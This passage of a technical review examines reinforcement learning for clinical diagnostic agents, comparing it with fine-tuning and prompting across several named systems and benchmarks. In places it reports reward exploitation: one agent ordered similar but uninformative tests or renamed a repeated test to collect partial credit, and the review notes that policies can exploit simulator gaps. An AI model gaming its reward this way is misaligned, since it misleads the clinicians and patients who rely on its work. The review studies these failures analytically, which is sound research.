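|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | Whole trajectory | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Correct final diagnosis | Separate turns | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Knowledge graph | Separate turns | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The scores measure diagnostic accuracy on MedR-Bench, a set of cases based on published reports, as judged by GPT-4o. The untrained models scored 0.44 and 0.46. Splitting encounters into turns made little difference by itself, but it let the researchers select good turns, and selecting them helped the smaller model. The larger model's final scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02. The best model's score had a standard deviation of 0.024 over three evaluation runs, so these differences are too small to interpret.

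A warm start was useful but not essential. The researchers also ran GRPO directly on six untrained models.

| Starting model | Untrained | RL only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B Medical | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
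| MedGemma-27B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The warm start raised final accuracy by 0.03 to 0.09. Every model still improved without it, including Qwen3.5-9B, the model Jeong used, so neither that model nor the lack of a warm start makes failure inevitable. The tasks were also more tightly structured than Jeong's, with at most one test per turn and eight turns in all. These experiments compare accuracy, so they show that a warm start improves accuracy but not that it steadies response lengths or turn counts.

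*MedAction* reports another kind of collapse, in which the policy began to order the same common test panels whatever the patient's symptoms. Adding a small entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the policy's token choices, prevented this. The policy also sometimes reordered the same test under a different name, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

A reward for ordering the right tests also helped. With a reward for the diagnosis alone, the 27B model's accuracy was 0.69 on MedR-Bench and 0.64 on a harder test set. Adding credit for tests documented in the case report raised these scores to 0.75 and 0.73. But when the researchers gave partial credit for tests or diagnoses that resembled the right ones, the model learned to order similar but uninformative tests, or to name the wrong disease in the right organ system. A stricter reward gave credit for a documented test only if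 the agent's next diagnosis was no further from the correct one in the knowledge graph. Compared with rewarding any documented test, this cut the share of tests followed by a worse diagnosis from 15.2% to 4.6%. Accuracy was 0.77 instead of 0.75 on MedR-Bench and still 0.73 on the harder test set. These modest accuracy results are a better guide to the stricter reward's clinical value than the drop from 15.2% to 4.6%, which was measured with the same graph distance that the reward uses.

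### Similar problems outside medicine

Non-clinical agents have related problems. In the Tool-Star experiment described earlier, training collapsed when the developers removed the mask that kept tool results out of the loss. Training can also stall. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps, call software tools, write code and control a simulated household robot, and rewarded them only for completing the task.

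Given 2,048 attempts at each coding problem, the untrained model solved 69% of the training set at least once. The best standard RL method succeeded on 64% of single attempts and never exceeded that 69%. GRPO can't learn from problems on which every attempt fails. Murphy and Saenz's agents met the same limit when the supervised examples contained no emergencies.

To address stalled progress, Szot and colleagues have the model write a short strategy before each action. They sample the strategies with more randomness than the actions, and sometimes show the model a failed strategy and ask for a different one. This raised the success rate to 73%, above the ceiling. A clinical version might vary the line of questioning between attempts, which should produce more useful differences than rewording one question. The training curves average three seeds, so the evidence is stronger than a single run's,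 but it doesn't show whether the method would prevent the failures Jeong describes.

Distillation also becomes harder over many turns in general-purpose agents. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the student's text becomes steadily less probable under the teacher as a trajectory continues, and that longer training does not solve the problem. Changes in the teacher can't explain this mismatch, because its parameters are fixed in that study. *TurnOPD* (2026) points to a likely cause. The student's early actions change later observations, and therefore the situations in which the teacher must give guidance. For example, if the student skips the question about medicines, the teacher must advise on the rest of a consultation that it would have conducted differently.

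This is another possible explanation for Jeong's distillation failures, and it suggests different remedies. The curriculum method has the teacher write some of the turns early in training, then gradually shifts all of them to the student. *State-OPD* (2026) removes the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher's input, so the teacher responds to the state of the task without being influenced by the student's mistakes in reasoning.

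### What single-response training shares

Excessive length is not unique to agents, although Jeong describes all three failures as absent from single-turn training. The length-based reward that controlled it in the final run comes from earlier work on long reasoning in language models. Over-optimisation also occurs in RLHF. Other failures require a sequence of actions and replies.

| Problem | Can it occur with a single response? | What changes over many turns |
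|---|---|---|
| Responses grow until the software cuts them off | Yes | Replies and tool results use up the same context |
| The policy exploits the reward | Yes | It can also exploit gaps in the simulator |
| Outputs become too uniform | Yes | Different patients get the same tests |
| All attempts fail, so GRPO learns nothing | Yes | A single early mistake can ruin an attempt |
| The agent stops asking questions or using tools | No | It decides with less information |
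| Early mistakes change later observations | No | Both the student and the teacher face unfamiliar situations |
| The policy trains on the patient's words or tool results | No | The software has to mask them |

Developers can therefore reuse some methods from single-response training, including drift penalties, length limits and entropy bonuses. But these methods work on tokens, which are a poor measure of a consultation. The first few tokens of a message may determine whether the model asks another question or gives a diagnosis. A change in those tokens adds little to the average divergence over a long transcript, but it can end the encounter before the patient has mentioned her medicine. A developer who tracks only length and divergence could miss this change. Counting questions and tool calls as well, separately for routine cases and emergencies, can help reveal it.

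## Measured gains over single-response training, imitation and prompting

Whole-encounter training takes a lot of computing time and can be unstable, so it is justified only if it achieves something that methods needing less computation do not. The most informative experiment would train two copies of one model on the same set of cases. One copy would receive consultations cut off at various points and be rewarded only for its next message or diagnosis. The other would conduct the consultations itself and be rewarded for the whole encounter. Both would get the same computing time, since a whole encounter requires much more generated text per reward. Both would then be tested on simulated patients that neither had trained on.

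The main comparisons for four well-documented clinical systems use other baselines. The table ranks them by how much they hold fixed.

| System | Training cases | Longest encounter | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagAgent | 15,324 | 12 turns | The same models, untrained or fine-tuned on the same cases |
| Doctor-R1 | Up to 100,000 simulated patients | About 10 turns | The same model, untrained, fine-tuned or trained with PPO |
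| LA-CDM | Drawn from 2,400 patient records | Set by a token limit | The same system with parts removed |
| ResidencyRL | About 57,000 | 60 messages and 8 tool calls | The same model, untrained or given worked examples |

Outside medicine, Lang and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment by comparing whole-conversation feedback with per-turn labels, and found that whole-conversation feedback did modestly better.

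### DiagAgent against imitation

Qiu and colleagues trained three open models to order tests in DiagGym, their generator of test results. Each model first learned the output format from 1,000 selected examples. They then trained it on the full set of cases with GRPO, using five attempts per case over 200 training steps. A correct diagnosis earned 1 point, ordering the tests in a reference sequence earned up to 0.5 more, and finishing within 12 turns earned another 0.1.

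For the supervised baseline, the researchers converted all the training cases into dialogues and fine-tuned the same models on them. They then tested every version on 750 held-out hospital cases, using DiagGym to supply the examination results. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Starting model | Untrained | 1,000 examples | Full fine-tuning | RL, diagnosis and turn rewards | RL, all rewards |
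|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 36.1 | 45.3 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.6 | 32.0 | 47.1 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.9 | 35.5 | 47.6 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

Reinforcement learning beat full fine-tuning by about 16 points for the smaller Qwen model, 15 for the larger one and 6 for Llama. Fine-tuning for more passes through the same examples did not close the gap, because accuracy stopped improving after the third of ten passes. MedAction and TrustMed-RL, described in earlier sections, also gained accuracy when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning, so the finding that reinforcement learning improves on fine-tuning alone is well supported.

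The size of this gain is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned models learned from test results in real records but were evaluated in DiagGym, where the other models had trained. If DiagGym's test results are too typical of each disease, models trained there could learn to rely on them, which the fine-tuned models had no chance to do.

DeepSeek-v3 prepared the examples with access to the final diagnosis, choosing the most informative tests from the record and leaving out routine ones. Imitating these sequences exposes a model to few unhelpful results and gives it little practice in changing its approach. Better examples might therefore have narrowed the gap.

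The fine-tuned 7B model took about eight turns per case and ordered 51% of the reference tests. The version trained without a reward for matching those tests took 4.5 turns and ordered only 34%, but it named the right disease far more often. Much of its advantage therefore probably came from interpreting results better, or from reading DiagGym's results in particular. Single-response training could also teach a model to interpret results, by giving it a finished work-up and rewarding the diagnosis. Without a model trained that way for comparison, it is unclear how much of the 16-point advantage required practice on whole encounters.

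Adding the reward for reference tests made the agents order more of them. It improved accuracy by only about one point for the two smaller models and by 4.4 points for the 14B model, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

The 14B DiagAgent was about 11 points more accurate than the best of eleven other language models and two multi-agent prompting systems. DeepSeek-v3 took only about 2.5 turns per case, and the two multi-agent systems built on it took fewer. All the models received the same standard prompt, which had not been tuned to prevent early stopping. Given what MAI-DxO achieved with better prompts, this comparison is weak evidence of how well the best prompting can do.

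### Doctor-R1 and models trained on single responses

Doctor-R1 starts from Qwen3-8B and learns to question simulated patients. Lai and colleagues rewarded it for each message and for the final diagnosis, and gave it a memory of high-scoring past exchanges. Before each message, the software retrieves similar exchanges from this memory and adds them to the prompt.

They evaluated it mainly on two public tests. HealthBench grades a model's next reply in a given conversation against a rubric, so it measures a single response. MAQuE measures how well a model questions a simulated patient. The comparison also includes two medical models, UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, that Lai and colleagues classify as trained with single-response reinforcement learning.

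| Model | HealthBench score | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.1 | 49 | 43.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5 | – | – |
| PPO | 33.2 | – | – |
| Doctor-R1 without the memory | 31.7 | 56 | 82.2 |
| Doctor-R1 without per-message rewards | 32.6 | 52 | 63.2 |
| Doctor-R1 | 36.3 | 60 | 93.8 |
| UltraMedical-8B (single-response RL) | 22.2 | 52 | 80.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (single-response RL) | 16.3 | 40 | 60.8 |
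| DoctorAgent-RL (multi-turn RL) | 15.8 | 50 | 66.6 |

Doctor-R1 beats both single-response models by a wide margin, but this is poor evidence for multi-turn training. The model it was trained from already outscored both of them on HealthBench. DoctorAgent-RL, which was also trained over many turns, scored below UltraMedical-8B on all three measures. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute their ranking to the type of training.

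The comparison with fine-tuning is more useful because both models start from Qwen3-8B. Doctor-R1 scored 6.8 points higher than the fine-tuned model on HealthBench, but only 2.2 points higher without its memory. If the fine-tuned model also had no memory, 2.2 points is the better estimate of what reinforcement learning added.

The comparison with PPO is even less clear. Two of the PPO version's HealthBench scores, 39.40 for communication and 46.86 for context awareness, match those reported for a version with a simpler memory that retrieves exchanges by similarity alone. If the two are the same model, the gap between PPO and GRPO is partly due to the difference in memory.

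It is also hard to tell how far the system optimises whole encounters, because the GRPO formula in the paper's main text doesn't show how a reward for the final diagnosis is credited to the questions that led to it. The formula ranks one chosen reply above several rejected replies, and it contains their scores but not the policy's probabilities, which differs from standard GRPO as shown earlier.

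On MAQuE, the model's empathy score more than doubled after training, but its coverage of the relevant information rose only from 33.5 to 38.5, below GPT-4.1's 46.0. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 11 points. The reported accuracies are all whole percentages, which would fit a test of about 100 cases. If the test was that small, several of those 11 points could be due to chance.

Lai and colleagues also measured accuracy after different numbers of turns. Doctor-R1 rose from 36% after one turn to 58% after five, while GPT-4.1 rose from 33% to 54%. Further questions helped both models about equally, so better questioning accounts for little of Doctor-R1's lead, which grew from three points to four.

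Its scores on examination questions also rose, from 63.5% to 83.5% on MedQA and from 70% to 85% on MMLU, a broader multiple-choice test. These questions contain all the necessary facts, so the improvement can't come from learning to ask for missing information. Some of it may come from answering in a format the scoring software could read. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 20.5% on the same MMLU test, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices, which suggests that the software misread some models' answers.

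### Two kinds of training in one system

LA-CDM combines single-response training with reinforcement learning over whole encounters. One language model alternates between two roles. In the first, it reads a partial patient record and names the most likely of four abdominal conditions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues train this role on single responses, using supervised examples built from every partial record that the model's own choice of tests produces. In the second role, the model decides whether to order a test or give a diagnosis, and it learns from the reward for the whole encounter.

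The researchers train on one objective for a while and then switch to another, which they found much more stable than optimising all the objectives at once. The two roles share their parameters, so improving one also changes the other.

This design could show how much each kind of training contributes, but the ablation described earlier does not separate their effects, because removing the provisional diagnosis also removed that role's supervised training. A better test would keep the supervised role and have the system order tests from a fixed checklist. With only four possible conditions, a good checklist might do well.

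### ResidencyRL on its own scenarios

Liévin and colleagues compared their agent with its starting model on 200 standard consultations and 200 adversarial ones, which resemble the safety cases used in training. The cases were new, but they came from the same software as the training cases, and the grader used the same rubric as the training reward.

| Measure | Standard: before | Standard: after | Adversarial: before | Adversarial: after |
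|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis scored at least 4 out of 5 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Overall management, 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Social and lifestyle history, 1 to 5 | 1.31 | 2.64 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| Missed a critical question | – | – | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | – | – | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Contraindicated action | – | – | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Urgency set too low | – | – | 4.0% | 4.5% |

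Liévin and colleagues treat these results mainly as confirmation that the agent learned to optimise its training signal. The gain in management is about half a point. If the grader bias of roughly 0.3 points that they found with a different rubric also applied here, it would account for more than half of that gain.

The reductions in missed questions and red flags are more convincing because they depend more on what happened in the consultation than on how well the agent wrote, and because their confidence intervals don't overlap. The trained agent missed a red flag in 63 of the 200 adversarial cases, down from 91. This is a large improvement, but missing red flags at that rate would be alarming in a clinic.

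Better questioning improved diagnostic success only modestly. On standard cases, history scores rose sharply, but diagnostic success rose by only two points because the starting model usually had the right diagnosis already. On adversarial cases, diagnostic success rose from 81% to 88%, or 14 more patients in 200, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Urgency shows the same pattern. The starting model missed a red flag in almost half of the adversarial cases but set the urgency too low in only 4% of them. Training had little room to improve that figure and didn't. Even when the urgency is high enough, a missed flag can still matter, for example by leaving the next doctor without a fact that affects treatment.

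### Showing the model good consultations instead

Examples in the prompt can also pass on good behaviour, without further training. Liévin and colleagues put five complete consultations in the starting model's prompt before each of the 200 standard cases. In one version, the examples were the starting model's own highest-scoring consultations. In the other, they came from the best 10% of consultations generated at any time during reinforcement learning. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the training rubric.

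| Version | Diagnosis | Management | Communication | History-taking | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.864 | 0.825 | 0.508 | 0.401 | 16.8 |
| With its own best examples | 0.808 | 0.793 | 0.491 | 0.358 | – |
| With examples from training | No gain | 0.843 | 0.541 | 0.521 | 22.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.606 | 0.622 | 19.9 |

The model's own examples made it worse. The examples from training produced 54% of reinforcement learning's gain in history-taking, 34% in communication and 18% in management. A model can apparently copy which topics to ask about more easily than the judgement behind a treatment plan. These examples also led to the longest consultations but not the best results, so the model seems to have copied their thoroughness without learning which questions to leave out.

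However, five examples are a weak form of imitation, and fine-tuning on thousands of high-scoring consultations would be a stronger test. Liévin and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning would require curated expert trajectories, but their own training run produced many graded consultations. In Zhang, Bao and colleagues' work on clarifying questions, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring conversations taught a model when to ask almost as well as reinforcement learning did.

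Another simple alternative to training is an explicit instruction in the prompt. The starting model scored lowest on social and lifestyle history, and one added sentence might have raised that score considerably. As mentioned earlier, the trained agent also led with expert-designed prompts, which partly addresses this possibility.

### Which actions improve

Higher scores for whole encounters do not mean that each action is better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied this in general-purpose agents. They trained four- and eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, mainly with GRPO, and compared them with the same models before this training. The tasks included writing programs, querying databases, calling software tools and crossing a frozen lake on a grid. In the programming task, the agent submits a program, sees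 which tests it fails and tries again.

They first measured Pass@$(K,T)$, the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may take up to $T$ turns. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts succeed within the limit, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

The trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones even with up to 128 attempts per task. In some earlier work on single-response training, the untrained model caught up when given enough attempts, which suggests that such training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Training over many turns may instead extend what a model can do. But the single-response results come from different experiments and tasks, and some later studies of prolonged single-response training also report new abilities.

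To judge individual actions, the researchers stopped the trained and untrained models at the same points in a task and drew 16 possible next actions from each. Half the points came from the trained model's attempts and half from the untrained model's. On the frozen lake, software calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In the programming task, the score was the share of tests that the next program passed.

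| Measure | Programming | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the trained model's next action was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model's success when continuing after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success when continuing after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was no better than the untrained one at choosing an ordinary next action, and slightly worse on average. It did better than the untrained model after mistakes and late in an attempt. During training on the programming task, the reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single actions fell by 0.097.

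Most of these mistakes were artificial. On the lake, the software made a random move away from the goal, and in the programming task a smaller model damaged the code. The researchers also collected 191 cases where a model had made a real error in calling a tool. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these errors on its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model, so the result does not depend only on artificial mistakes.

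The programming measure scores a program by how many tests it passes immediately, so it gives no credit to a poor first version for revealing what to fix. Some of the apparent decline in the quality of single actions may therefore be a reasonable strategy of trying something and using the feedback. The frozen-lake score counts later consequences, but it assumes that the agent will play perfectly from then on, which neither model does. A clinical version of the programming measure would score each question by how well the agent could diagnose the patient immediately afterwards, which would undervalue a question that prepares for a better one.

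Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly helps a model carry out a sequence of plausible actions reliably. A small improvement at each turn can have a large effect over the whole sequence. In an invented example, an agent with a 90% chance of making an acceptable choice at each of 20 turns gets through all of them only 12% of the time. At 95% per turn, it does so 36% of the time.

Their evidence for this comes from token probabilities in command-line tasks. The untrained model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's individual actions than to its own, but complete successful attempts were far more probable under the trained model. However, the first measurement counts only actions, while the second also counts the reasoning written before them, so part of the large difference could come from a new style of reasoning.

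### When the agent has fewer turns

The trained models' advantage also depended on having enough turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the eight-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn budget and with the full budget. BudgetMix is the researchers' proposed remedy for this dependence.

| Task | Quarter: untrained | Quarter: usual RL | Quarter: BudgetMix | Full: untrained | Full: usual RL | Full: BudgetMix |
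|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| Programming | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Tool calls | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| Database queries | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning helped on all four tasks with the full turn budget, but with a quarter of it, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on every task. Some lake and tool-calling tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve every programming and database task in one turn, so impossible tasks do not explain the reversal.

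BudgetMix leaves the reward and training algorithm unchanged and varies only the number of turns. For each group of attempts, it picks a turn budget at random from ten levels between 10% and 100% of the maximum. The prompt gives the budget and the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns before succeeding gets no reward. The model therefore practices in situations where it has too few turns to try something and correct it later.

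Across both model sizes and three training algorithms, this raised success by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turn budget, 5.3 points with half and 4.0 points with three quarters. Results with the full budget stayed about the same or improved slightly. The quality of single actions no longer declined.

Rewarding individual steps was a less dependable remedy. On the frozen lake, rewarding each move by its exact value kept performance steady across budgets, as did GiGPO. On tool calls, where exact values are unavailable, as they are to clinical developers, GiGPO did little better than GRPO. Even scores from a strong language-model judge did not help consistently.

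### Clinical acts that cannot be undone

Zhu and colleagues did not test clinical tasks, so any medical conclusion is an extrapolation. Their findings are fairly reassuring for history-taking, because an agent can ask another question if one is useless, and an agent that recovers well from a poor start may serve the patient well.

In treatment, an agent that gives a blood thinner to a patient with a torn aorta may be unable to correct the mistake in later turns. Most simulated patients do not get worse during an encounter, so an agent could earn a high reward in training by habitually acting first and revising later.

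The measure of success also needs to change, because an agent can try a programming task eight times to get one good program but has only one attempt with a patient. Developers could give the trained and untrained versions identical records and test their first choice just before each irreversible act. They could also require a clinician's approval before the act. Evaluations could be repeated with different turn limits, since an agent trained with 60 questions may be allowed only eight in a busy service.

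BudgetMix might help with such limits, but it could also do harm in a consultation, because an agent that earns no reward when it runs out of turns has a reason to guess a diagnosis before the last turn (premature closure). A clinical version would need to reward the agent for handing the patient over to a doctor when it runs out of turns with too little evidence.

Qiu and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the comparison at matched points. They gave models the same partial hospital records and asked each to choose the next medical test. The 14B DiagAgent chose a test that appeared in the rest of the patient's record 68.5% of the time, about 44 percentage points more often than the next-best model. A model trained on whole encounters can evidently make good individual choices, at least when the reward also covers the choice of tests, as DiagAgent's did. But a match means only that the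 hospital had ordered the same test, and a mistaken test order is usually much easier to correct than a mistaken drug treatment.

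## Generalisation to new diseases, interfaces, hospitals and real patients

An agent trained in one simulator may learn how to interview patients in general, or only the patients that simulator produces. Tests that differ more from its training help show which it has learned. What each test changes matters, because a test can introduce a new disease while keeping the same model playing the patient and the same grader scoring the agent.

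New cases from the training software, discussed in the previous section, are the least demanding test of generalisation. Liévin and colleagues treat their tests of ResidencyRL on material from outside that software as the main evidence. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if training had no effect.

| Test | Cases | What was new to the agent | Who or what scored it | Result, starting model against trained agent |
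|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE Mx | 120, with three visits each | Repeat visits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Management reasoning 80.1% against 88.4% (p < 0.001) |
| Oncology | 300 | The specialty, and records from a referring doctor | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trained agent better in 42.9% of cases and worse in 18.6% (p < 0.001) |
| AgentClinic, examination cases | 215 | The simulator | Benchmark's own check of the diagnosis | 81.4% against 85.6% (p = 0.18) |
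| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 200 | The simulator and the source of the cases | Benchmark's own check of the diagnosis | 53.5% against 60.0% (p = 0.08) |
| CRAFT-MD, interview and free-text diagnosis | 1,273 | The simulator | Benchmark's own check of the diagnosis | 58.1% against 62.8% (not significant) |
| Telehealth, automatic scoring | 299 | Cases designed by clinicians, and a new set of prompts and tools | Gemini models | Case-specific criteria 3.93 against 4.43 out of 5 (p < 0.001) |
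| Telehealth, clinicians' scoring | 97 | As above | Physicians who did not know which agent was which | Physicians preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases |

Three of the automatic tests use Gemini graders, as training did, and show clear gains. The tests that only count correct diagnoses show smaller, less certain gains. Grader bias could explain part of this difference. Training may also have improved history-taking and planning more than diagnosis, which would fit the clinicians' judgements.

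### Repeat visits and a new specialty

In AMIE Mx, the patient returns twice, and the agent must adjust its plan as symptoms change and test results arrive. The format comes from *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, in which actors played the patients and specialist physicians rated the plans. The ResidencyRL test replaced the actors with a simulated patient and the specialists with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

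The trained agent's score for communication rose from 83.7% to 92.2%, and its score for clinical skills from 79.6% to 84.8%. Its scores for adherence to guidelines and memory between visits rose by about 2.5 points each, and both gains were significant. The score for diagnosis and management barely changed (90.4% against 90.7%, p = 0.21).

The agent trained only on single visits, so it had no practice at follow-up. It still kept its lead across all three visits, by 4.3, 4.0 and 5.4 points. This is good evidence that training improved more than its handling of first appointments, although the grader came from the same model family as the one used in training.

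The oncology test covers 21 types of solid tumour and 10 types of blood cancer. The agent can open the referring doctor's findings but still has to question the patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared its plans with plans written by oncologists. The trained agent's plan was more complete in 34.8% of cases and less complete in 10.5%, and was also more often the more accurate of the two. The two agents tied on safety and triage in most cases, and the difference was not significant (11.1% against 6.8%, p = 0.21).

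The reinforcement learning did not include oncology, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's earlier training presumably covered a great deal about cancer. The test therefore shows that better interviewing and planning carried over to a subject already covered in that earlier training. Oncologists who made blinded comparisons of 100 of the cases reported that the agent trained with reinforcement learning took more targeted histories and recognised warning signs earlier.

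### New simulators and clinician-designed cases

On AgentClinic, the trained agent correctly diagnosed about nine more of the 215 examination cases than its starting model, and 13 more of the 200 hospital cases. Either difference could be due to chance. The trained agent still asked more questions, averaging 15.8 turns on the hospital cases against 11.2 for the starting model.

CRAFT-MD allows a closer look, because it gives the model the same case in full or makes the model ask.

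| What the model received | Form of the answer | Starting model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | Free text | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Interview | Free text | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Complete vignette | Four choices | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Interview | Four choices | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| Summary of the interview | Four choices | 83.5% | 84.7% |

Liévin and colleagues report that none of these differences was significant on its own, although the confidence intervals for the free-text interview barely overlap. The interview produced the largest gain, which they see as a sign of better information gathering. But free-text diagnosis also improved by 3.2 points when the model was given the whole case instead of interviewing the patient, and the shortfall from interviewing narrowed only from 23.2 points to 21.7. Most of the improvement on this test therefore probably came from how the agent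 reached or worded its diagnosis.

The telehealth comparison is more persuasive because physicians judged it. Both agents used a set of prompts and tools that experts had tuned for the starting model, which should have given that model an advantage. Physicians found the trained agent's information gathering more complete in 90.7% of the 97 cases and its management plan more appropriate in 75.3%. They saw no difference in the safety of the plans in 54.6% of cases, judged the trained agent's plan safer in 42.3% and judged the starting model's safer in 3.1%. They found no significant difference in how often the agents invented facts.

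One case involved a suspected transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The starting model advised emergency care after a very short exchange, then invented the medical history in its clinical note. The trained agent spent about ten turns asking about risk factors and family history before sending the patient to hospital. Liévin and colleagues see no meaningful delay in this. An accurate note is better than an invented one, but ten turns of typing could still take a real patient several minutes.

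### Unfamiliar tasks in a record system

In the MedUIGym experiments, Qiao and colleagues tested transfer in work done through a computer screen. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on successful attempts at record-system tasks, then continued training with DPO, PPO or GRPO on 2,000 other tasks. They tested the models on the eight collections that supplied the training tasks and on nine external ones. Scores are averages out of 100.

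| Training | 4B, familiar collections | 4B, external collections | 9B, familiar collections | 9B, external collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.4 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 14.1 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 11.2 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 18.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 16.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 22.2 |

GRPO gave the best average in every column. DPO helped only on the familiar collections.

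Most of the average gain on external tasks comes from two collections of prediction tasks, which account for about 70% of the larger model's total external gain and almost 90% of the smaller model's. In one of them, AgentRx, the agent predicts from the first 48 hours of intensive care whether a patient will die in hospital. Most such patients survive, so a model can raise its accuracy by predicting survival more often, and we can't tell from accuracy alone whether this happened. The larger model had also reached 85.0% on AgentRx through fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and scored 84.4% after GRPO.

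Some of GRPO's contribution was to restore performance lost during fine-tuning. On MedAgentBench v2, which tests chart retrieval and clinical orders, fine-tuning cut the smaller model's success rate from 33.3% to 12.7%, and GRPO brought it back to 33.0%. On PhysicianBench, where the agent must complete every part of a clinical workflow, both models scored zero before and after training.

The external tasks also have more in common with the training tasks than the word "external" suggests. One external collection consists of new questions about the same MIMIC-IV database that supplied some of the training tasks, and the agents used the same simulated record system throughout. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the agents would perform in a hospital with different software. Changing the interface can greatly affect performance. GLM-5.3-Flash, which had no training in MedUIGym,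 averaged 69.3 on external tasks when it used database queries and similar tools, but 43.5 when it worked through the screen.

### Questions the record cannot answer

A question about a hospital record may assume a fact that the record lacks. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this with 5,486 pairs of questions built from MIMIC-IV. The two questions in each pair differ in a single condition, and only one can be answered from the record. In one example, the agent has to find the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above a threshold. The record shows a dose at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it, so the correct answer is that no such dose exists.

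The agent searches the database with code. On an unanswerable question, it succeeds only if it declines to answer and its searches show why. Seven large untrained models averaged 62.2% on answerable questions and 37.9% on unanswerable ones. GPT-4.1 declined to answer 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, but it had the evidence to justify only about a third of those refusals.

The researchers then trained five smaller models, first on successful examples and then with reinforcement learning. Each cell gives success on answerable questions, then on unanswerable ones.

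| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then PPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.2% / 0.0% | 30.6% / 19.9% | 39.4% / 34.0% | 47.4% / 35.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% / 0.5% | 33.8% / 22.8% | 29.9% / 22.8% | 51.8% / 39.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% / 5.9% | 42.4% / 34.7% | 70.4% / 62.6% | 67.9% / 54.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.0% / 0.6% | 48.8% / 40.3% | 62.8% / 58.5% | 62.8% / 37.7% |
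| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.1% / 0.3% | 52.5% / 31.8% | 25.1% / 23.1% | 49.1% / 39.7% |

Reinforcement learning usually improved on the results of fine-tuning, and the best 14-billion-parameter model beat all seven large models on unanswerable questions. Two exceptions matter for safety. GRPO made the 32-billion-parameter model much better at answering but slightly worse at recognising when it should not answer, and PPO made the Llama model worse at both. Testing only answerable questions would have missed the GRPO model's decline. The same GPT-5.2 grader supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gains may reflect that grader's biases.

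The content of the training examples mattered more than the algorithm. When Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model only on answerable questions, its success on unanswerable ones stayed near zero, and the reverse was also true. Training on a mixture gave it some success on both. In simulated consultations, almost every patient has a disease to find, so an agent trained only on such patients may similarly learn to diagnose disease in healthy people.

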